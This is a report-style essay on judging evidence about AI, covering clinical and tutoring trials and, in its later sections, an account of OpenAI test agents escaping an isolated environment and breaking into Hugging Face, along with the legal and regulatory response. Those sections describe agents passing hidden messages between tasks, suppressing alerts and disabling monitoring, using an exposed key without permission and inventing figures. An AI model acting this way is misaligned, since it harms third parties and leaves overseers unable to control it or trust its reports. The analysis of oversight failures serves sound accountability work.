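Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an almost identical tool at Penda, but their main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in. The researchers lost touch with only about 1% of patients.

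Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was ambitious for a tool that only comments on notes. A large benefit is unlikely given their result, but a small one remains possible.

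The proxy improved again in a review of 2,000 visits, where the odds that the clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult. The expert panel considered 918 of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, which limited how much the alerts could help patients.

A Nairobi clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. This may well be a real benefit, but she can't be sure what she would have done without the tool, and catching a defect early might not change a count of treatment failures within 14 days.

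### Mammography: an outcome fixed in advance

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening sets a higher standard. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Before the trial, the researchers chose as their main outcome the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between two screenings. These include cancers that the screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous.

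Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These two results differ, so it matters which one the researchers chose beforehand. If the groups were the same size, the percentages would imply the following numbers for every 100 cancers in the group without AI.

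| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 74 | 95 |
| Diagnosed between screenings | 26 | 23 |

Screening with AI found about 21 more cancers, but only about three fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Some of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. A company that could choose its measure after seeing the results would probably advertise the increase in cancers found.

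The trial still supports the use of AI, because the researchers set out to show that AI was no worse than usual practice on interval cancers, and they did. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. It would take many more years to learn whether using AI reduces deaths from breast cancer.

### Three AI tutors

Education researchers usually give effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation on an exam is 11 points, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations is about three points, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of 60% of it.

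The size of the unit depends on whose scores the researchers use. The researchers in Tennessee used the spread among all pupils in the schools, including those who needed no remedial lessons. The same gain would look larger if measured against the spread among remedial pupils alone, whose scores are probably closer together.

The table compares three trials that reported results in 2026. The figures come from Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026), and Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), with details from Playtech's *AI la facultate*.

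| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Guided Learning in Google's Gemini | Khan Academy's practice site with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | A GPT-4o assistant on the university's course site |
| Sample | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Duration | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
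| Comparison group | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Classes without the assistant |
| Measure | Maths test | Maths test | Final grade |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per year | −0.37 between classes of the same course |
| An average pupil moves from the 50th percentile to | 60th | 52nd or 53rd | 36th |

All three numbers are less certain than they look. The plausible range for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, from almost nothing to a very large gain. Google equates 0.26 with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, but that figure is large partly because pupils there typically gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a year. The average also obscures a difference between grades. Grade 8 pupils with Gemini scored about 0.35 standard deviations higher than their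 comparison group, while grade 7 pupils scored 0.08 lower. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most.

At Maryland, the drop of 0.37 standard deviations, or 4.12 points out of 100, comes from the 1,353 students whose courses had classes both with and without the assistant. Across all 2,379 students, the drop was 2.88 points and not statistically significant.

### Why the tutor results differ

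The most obvious difference is how much pupils used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes completed at least the 12 hours Google had asked for. In Tennessee, nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains were about what researchers would expect from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so Khanmigo may have added little.

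Fewer than 15% of the Maryland students with access ever used the assistant, which makes the fall in grades hard to explain. If it harmed only its users, and a similar share used it in the compared courses, each user would have lost about

4.12 / 0.146 ≈ 28 points,

which is hard to believe. Access may also have affected people who never opened the assistant. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) mentions signs that students went to office hours less and spent less time with instructors and classmates. With only 30 instructors, though, chance differences between them could also explain part of the fall. The trial is better evidence that offering the assistant did not help than that using it costs a student four points.

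Teachers also played very different roles. In Sierra Leone, they set the goal of each lesson, wrote the opening prompts, had pupils share a device in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Google therefore tested this whole way of teaching, so some of the gain may have come from the pair work or the excitement of using tablets. The Tennessee pupils had a teacher in the room but had to decide for themselves when to ask Khanmigo for help. Maryland's students mostly asked for answers, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% of their requests were for feedback on their own work.

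Other trials suggest that the teacher's role matters, but that giving teachers AI is not enough. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses. But a trial of an AI assistant with 193 teachers in Turkey found no average change in their pupils' exam results. The pupils became less motivated, and those of weaker teachers did worse, according to The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*.

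A tutor will look better in a trial if the alternative is poor. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software in at least some of the comparison sessions. In Maryland, students in the comparison group could use ChatGPT or Gemini whenever they liked, so that trial compared another chatbot with whatever students already used.

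Finally, it matters whether pupils take the test without AI, because AI directly raises scores on work done with it, making those scores a poor measure of learning. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in Turkey in which pupils who practised with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without it, then scored 17% worse on the test. Pupils who used a version designed to give hints solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the test than those without ChatGPT.

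Final grades like Maryland's usually include homework, which students in either group could have done with a chatbot. The trial across 19 universities avoided this problem by relying mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams.

An ordinary chatbot can help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in supervised sessions, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests they then took without it, and the gain was still there a week later, though the quality of their essays changed little.

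### Developers' trials and independent ones

OpenAI funded the first Penda study, selected the doctors who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the second study. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues state that OpenAI had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Two of the second study's researchers hold stock options in Penda, so that study was not fully independent either.

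Both teams found that notes and decisions improved, with no clear change for patients. The OpenAI-funded study sounds much more favourable, but the two studies differ mainly in which result each team chose as its main one.

Google ran the Sierra Leone trial with Fab AI, an education organisation. Google took the sensible precautions of publishing its plan in advance and hiring an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and score the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The trial's result is still several times larger than that of the Tennessee trial, which research councils and foundations funded. This fits a pattern of developers reporting larger benefits, but two trials can't establish that pattern when their countries, lessons and comparison groups differ so much.

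Developers can also influence which number people remember from an independent trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan says the organisation he founded had no part in the Tennessee study. He "anchors" on a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the main estimate. This is the implied effect of a full year of active participation in the second year, though he calls it a secondary analysis.

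The University of Maryland is a useful counterexample because it developed the assistant, tested it before offering it to every instructor, and publicised the bad result. Forty courses still have access, and their instructors now receive guidance.

### Four checks for a reader

A reader can check most trials in a few minutes by looking for four things:

- Registration: did the researchers enter their plan in a public registry before they saw the results? The teams behind the second Penda trial and the Sierra Leone and Tennessee trials all registered theirs. Oreopoulos and Low registered two main outcomes, and results from the second, a state exam, are still to come.
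- A pre-stated outcome: is the headline about the measure the researchers chose beforehand? University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts a secondary result in its title, though its opening lines do mention that patients' outcomes did not significantly change.
- Data: who held the data, and can anyone else analyse them? According to the AEA RCT Registry, no data or analysis code from Sierra Leone is public, and there is no restricted data set to request. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to deposit anonymised data within a year of publication.
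- Null results: did the researchers publish findings that showed no effect? Google disclosed that it had dropped a planned analysis of five areas of maths because the test had too few questions on each.

The last check is hard to apply to a single paper, because an unpublished trial leaves little trace outside a registry. Suppose that a developer runs ten independent trials of a useless tool. By the usual standard, each has a 2.5% chance of a significantly favourable result, so the chance of at least one is

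1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

Google plans trials in several countries and has promised to release reports as the trials proceed. It will deserve more trust if it also publishes disappointing results.

### What trials miss

Trials are usually too short to show slow effects. During the first Penda study, the share of AI-group visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians were learning from the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on AI could instead erode clinicians' skills. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to take the tool away after a year or two and see how well clinicians manage without it.

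Trials need very large samples to detect rare harms and benefits. Only six patients died during the second Penda trial, and its researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial had fewer than 10,000, so its finding of no safety problem is only mildly reassuring.

Effects on a whole society are even harder to measure, because a trial changes things for some people while the world around them stays the same. A pupil who moves from the 50th to the 60th percentile may win a university place that would otherwise have gone to someone else. If every pupil had the same tutor, they might all know more maths, but the number of university places would not change. Governments might also respond to good tutors by hiring fewer teachers, which a comparison of classrooms within a school would not detect.

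The tools also change faster than researchers can publish. Both Penda studies tested GPT-4o, which several generations of newer models have since surpassed, and Google replaced the model in its Sierra Leone trial after six weeks. A newer model may give better advice, but any benefit would still depend on clinicians following it and pupils asking for help.

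## The Hugging Face attack: OpenAI's safety promises against the record

Outside researchers can't watch a developer test an unreleased model, so the public depends on what the developer says about its own precautions. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outsiders could then compare some of OpenAI's statements with what happened.

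### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release could exploit software flaws. The research model did most of the damage. Copies of both models worked as agents, which can take actions on a computer, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

The agents had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that they got online through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Very hard tasks seem to have encouraged this behavior. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

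The dates in the table come from a technical report that OpenAI published later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another in the internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
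| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose models were behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the attack |
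| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. About 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, which takes the figure from the state's complaint. The agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but it had to rebuild machines and replace stolen credentials.

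### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. When Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered Hugging Face's disclosure on 20 July, the public still did not know whose AI agents were behind the intrusion.

A day later, OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is accurate but rather generous to OpenAI. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The break-in had ended a week earlier. According to California's complaint, however, Hugging Face informed OpenAI.

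The earlier warnings are more damaging than the late discovery. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and staff investigated both times. They let the test continue after the first alert. After the second, they repaired what they had found and restarted the tests two days later, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

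### Promises that outsiders could and could not check

OpenAI's main safety promises are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets thresholds called High and Critical for dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. A separate document covers the company's legal duties, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains.

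In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could pose a High cybersecurity risk, and that it would reduce that risk with a "layered safety stack" (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

| What OpenAI said | What it later reported | Could outsiders check beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces the risks of High models before deployment | The research model did most of the damage without being deployed | In part: releases are public, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient |
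| It requires safeguards during development for Critical models | On 7 August, after the attack, it found that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical | No |
| It protects against cyber risks in layers | It had switched off several layers for the test | Only for released products |
| It runs such tests in a "highly isolated environment" | Agents had reached the internet in May and did so again in July | No |
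| It monitors its models robustly (in California's summary) | It saw warnings in May and June and did not stop the tests | No |

Hugging Face's disclosure let outsiders check only the claim about isolation. Its records contained the name of an OpenAI server, which is independent evidence that the agents had got out, but they could not show what OpenAI's monitors had detected in June. The public knows about those alerts because OpenAI published them, although Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the company was under heavy pressure from security researchers and executives to explain itself.

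OpenAI used the phrase "highly isolated environment" in the same post that announced the escape. The phrase described the design, which did restrict the agents to a single route for installing software. But a reader in June could not have found out that agents had already used that route to get online.

OpenAI may not have broken the Preparedness Framework, because the promise about High models covers deployment and OpenAI does not appear to have classified the research model as Critical before the attack. As with Grok's images, a developer's models could seriously harm outsiders without crossing a threshold that required anything of the company. OpenAI has since decided to rewrite its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

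OpenAI also points out that its products have protections the test lacked. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is relevant to customers, but the harm to Hugging Face came from a test, and developers will still need to run tests without safeguards to measure what a model can do.

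### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its public benefit corporation on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, that it monitored its models robustly, and that its test environments were strong enough to stop a model from breaking out. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

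California relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people, and the claim under it doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. For that claim, the state argues that the risk to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

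The claim about misleading statements depends heavily on OpenAI's wording. American courts generally do not treat vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, as deception. No reasonable person would rely on a sentence such as "we take safety seriously", and no evidence could prove it false. Records can contradict a factual claim such as "the test machines had no route to the internet" or "staff review every alert within 30 minutes". California has to show that OpenAI's assurances were factual enough to be likely to deceive the public, but it need not prove that OpenAI intended to deceive. Words like "robust" and "appropriate" fall between puffery and factual claims, and OpenAI may well argue that they are puffery.

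Unfortunately, a sentence that passes the five-question test is also the easiest to use against the developer in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely.

California and OpenAI also disagree about whether the attack was foreseeable. Bonta calls it entirely foreseeable, while OpenAI has called it a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The alerts in OpenAI's own timeline are evidence that an escape was foreseeable. A post from around the time of the disclosure is further evidence. In it, OpenAI described a new model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its test environment where earlier models would have stopped. Neither source shows that anyone at OpenAI expected the agents to attack another company.

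The complaint also cites a count that OpenAI gave Bonta's office, by which its agents escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that these self-reported incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, the state can cite the total number of incidents but can't say how serious most of them were.

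OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that California's lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

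OpenAI has a point on both counts. Its technical report contains much of the best evidence against it. Other developers have had accidents too, and four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI under the same law on 12 November. In that case, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. But a competitor's accident does not make a misleading statement true, and a company can publish a great deal about one incident while withholding the details of dozens of others. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

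California wants court-ordered changes, the profits from any misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two named defendants would owe

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

If each misled Californian were one violation, a million of them would bring the sum to $5 billion.

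### Six disclosed cases

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, which is model behaviour that goes against the developer's or user's intentions. It began by publishing six cases, which Financial Express lists with the dates OpenAI discovered them.

| Discovered in 2026 | Case |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Agents put files on public websites to share them, although their task allowed only local files |
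| 25 May | A model used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it wanted and made some up |
| 25 May | An unreleased model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it in an answer |
| 25 May | Models passed messages between separate training tasks through an internal software store |
| 9 July | During the training of the GPT-5.6 series, copies of a model wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour |
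| 9 August | An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries |

The message-passing case is the most significant because the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in the same way. OpenAI knew of the behaviour in May but disclosed it about four months later. If it had disclosed it sooner, other developers could have checked their own systems during those months.

OpenAI used to collect several cases before publishing them, but it has now promised to report sooner, even when it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour. Each report is to cover what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the problem, how far it investigated, what remains unknown and what it will change. This is a considerable improvement, but OpenAI still chooses the cases, and six examples can't show how common such behaviour is. The six did not include an intrusion into Australian government websites,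 which California dates to June.

### What a count of incidents can show

Like the AI Index's totals of recorded incidents, the figure of 80 comes without a denominator. In simplified form,

recorded incidents = runs × share of runs with an incident × share of incidents noticed.

The invented figures in the table show how a company's count could quadruple for three quite different reasons.

| | Runs | Runs with an incident | Share noticed | Recorded incidents |
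|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 20 |
| More use | 4 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 80 |
| Worse behaviour | 1 million | 4 in 10,000 | 20% | 80 |
| Better detection | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 80 |

Better detection would make the public safer, but the headlines would be the same. Something like this probably happened in the autumn. The non-profits allege that the number of events under investigation at several developers rose from dozens to hundreds to thousands within months of the attack. Models are unlikely to have become that much worse so quickly. More likely, the companies began to search records they had never examined.

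The most useful denominator for an incident rate would be the number of runs in which a model could use tools, listed separately for each model and for tests with and without safeguards. OpenAI could supply this number, since it has already searched millions of records of training and test runs. It could also estimate the share of incidents it notices by planting known violations among ordinary runs and counting how many its monitors catch.

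A company would also need a fixed definition of one incident and a scale of severity. Bonta counts the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents, as one incident, but a single uploaded file might also count as one. A plain total can also hide a rise in severity. In OpenAI's data from one training run, the rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

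### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI changed its practices within weeks of the attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, links the new safeguards to both the attack and the company's finding about Astra. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the new targets for monitoring. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

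On 20 September, a research model in training still got limited internet access through a gap in the restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Around the end of the month, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses both decisions and praises OpenAI for the cancellation and for being open about it.

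These decisions are better evidence that OpenAI will act on bad results than any policy document is. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported the company's claim that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the September escape came a month after OpenAI described its tighter controls, so they were not yet good enough.

OpenAI then had its own models attack the rebuilt environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, reports that the models escaped from reinforced virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be separate. OpenAI strengthened its defences in response.

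### Which new commitments outsiders could verify

On 18 November, two days after California sued, OpenAI set out its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A separate page, *Control Room*, covers its system for stopping jobs. The automatic stop in the table is from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Commitment | Measurable? | Proof an outsider would need |
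|---|---|---|
| Model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job | Yes | Times from surprise drills, including the slowest |
| The stopping system covers every research job that runs a model, and output also stops if the system itself fails | Yes | A separate record of all such jobs, and a drill with the system switched off |
| A job stops automatically if monitors see a model reach the internet | Yes | Planted breaches, with the share caught |
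| Frontier models train with no live internet access | Yes, once OpenAI defines "frontier" | Network records, and an attempt by outside testers to get out |
| OpenAI's strongest models continually attack the containment | Only as an activity | Gaps found, their severity and the time taken to repair them |
| Monitors cover "most" settings and all internal use with tools | Only the part about tools | Share of jobs covered, and share of planted violations caught |
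| A safety review precedes each new stage | In part | The reviews themselves, including those that ended in refusal |

OpenAI's most precise promise is the 35-second limit, but it only covers the time after someone decides to stop the job. The August targets allow an hour for raising an alert and judging it. The Hugging Face log has at least 17,000 events over about 60 hours, or roughly 280 an hour. At that pace, agents would take about 280 actions in the hour and about three more in the 35 seconds. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came 11 days after the agents regained internet access.

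Stopping the agents within an hour would still have been a great improvement, since they needed almost 13 hours to get from one server process to administrator access across several of Hugging Face's systems. But on 27 June, staff received an alert and advised against stopping, so no stopping system would have helped, however fast. OpenAI therefore needs to publish the rule for when staff must order a stop, and how often they let a job continue after such an alert.

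An automatic stop avoids this problem because it leaves no room for a mistaken judgement, but it works only if the monitoring works. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites an OpenAI report from early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Drills should therefore include agents that try to avoid detection. OpenAI should also publish how many drills it ran. xAI left out the equivalent number for its child-safety test.

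The commitment to safety reviews is the hardest to assess. OpenAI wants each review to rest on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as in aviation. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star", so a review without a safety case would not yet break the commitment. OpenAI also writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not commit it to consulting the group. A promise to publish a summary of every review, with the names of those who approved it, would be much easier to check.

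Four outside evaluators signed agreements in November to work inside OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They could ask for the drill times and alert records, though Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access is less than Sam Altman pledged.

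## California's SB 53: when a published safety framework becomes binding

A developer that breaks a voluntary safety promise usually risks little more than bad publicity. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine those that don't. The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer, so a developer's obligations depend heavily on how it words its own rules.

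### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The table is based on the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation.

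| Document | Who must produce it | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | No later than deployment | The public |
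| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The same office, or in urgent cases an authority such as the police |

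The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard. A company could arguably cover outside testing by writing that it seldom uses outside testers.

A developer can include the transparency report in a system card. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

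The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about compliance with their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report dangers and breaches to the attorney general, and the developer may not punish them for it. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Employees in other roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

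A large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have required developers to hire outside auditors from 2030 to check whether they followed their own protocols. Legislators dropped this requirement from the final law.

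### What counts as catastrophic

The law's duties concern catastrophic risk, and the definition has two parts. The developer's model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
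- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The law requires both the scale of harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. This makes it much narrower than it appears in some summaries, such as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which list the two requirements as alternatives.

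Most everyday social harms fall outside the definition. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the deaths would count as 60 separate incidents, and giving bad advice to a person in despair is not one of the three kinds of conduct it covers. Grok's sexualised images, data centre emissions, lost jobs and worse exam results don't qualify either. Legislators wrote SB 53 for rare and extreme events, so a developer can comply with it without publishing any outcome indicators.

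Even the attack on Hugging Face may not have been reportable. The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The most plausible remaining ground for reporting it is that a model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring. That ground applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute each of these conditions.

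OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 24 August). The company wants developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would cover a case like Hugging Face even if no one died. But a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to report what they find, and OpenAI's monitoring had already raised alerts before the attack.

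### GPT-5.3-Codex and one sentence in a table

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. For models with this classification, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires, among other safeguards, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". This means that before its own staff use such a model widely, OpenAI needs protection against the model itself misbehaving, as well as against people misusing it.

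The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged within days that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the High classification was "activating the associated safeguards", a phrase that The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* highlights. But in a later section, OpenAI wrote that it did not monitor internal use in real time, so its monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

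OpenAI answered that it had complied with SB 53 and that the sentence in the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column explaining the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. A second table, on long-range autonomy, calls for a misalignment report whenever a model is High in any tracked category, and can be read either way. OpenAI may well have meant what it now describes, but the plain wording supports the Midas Project's reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, also found the text unambiguous.

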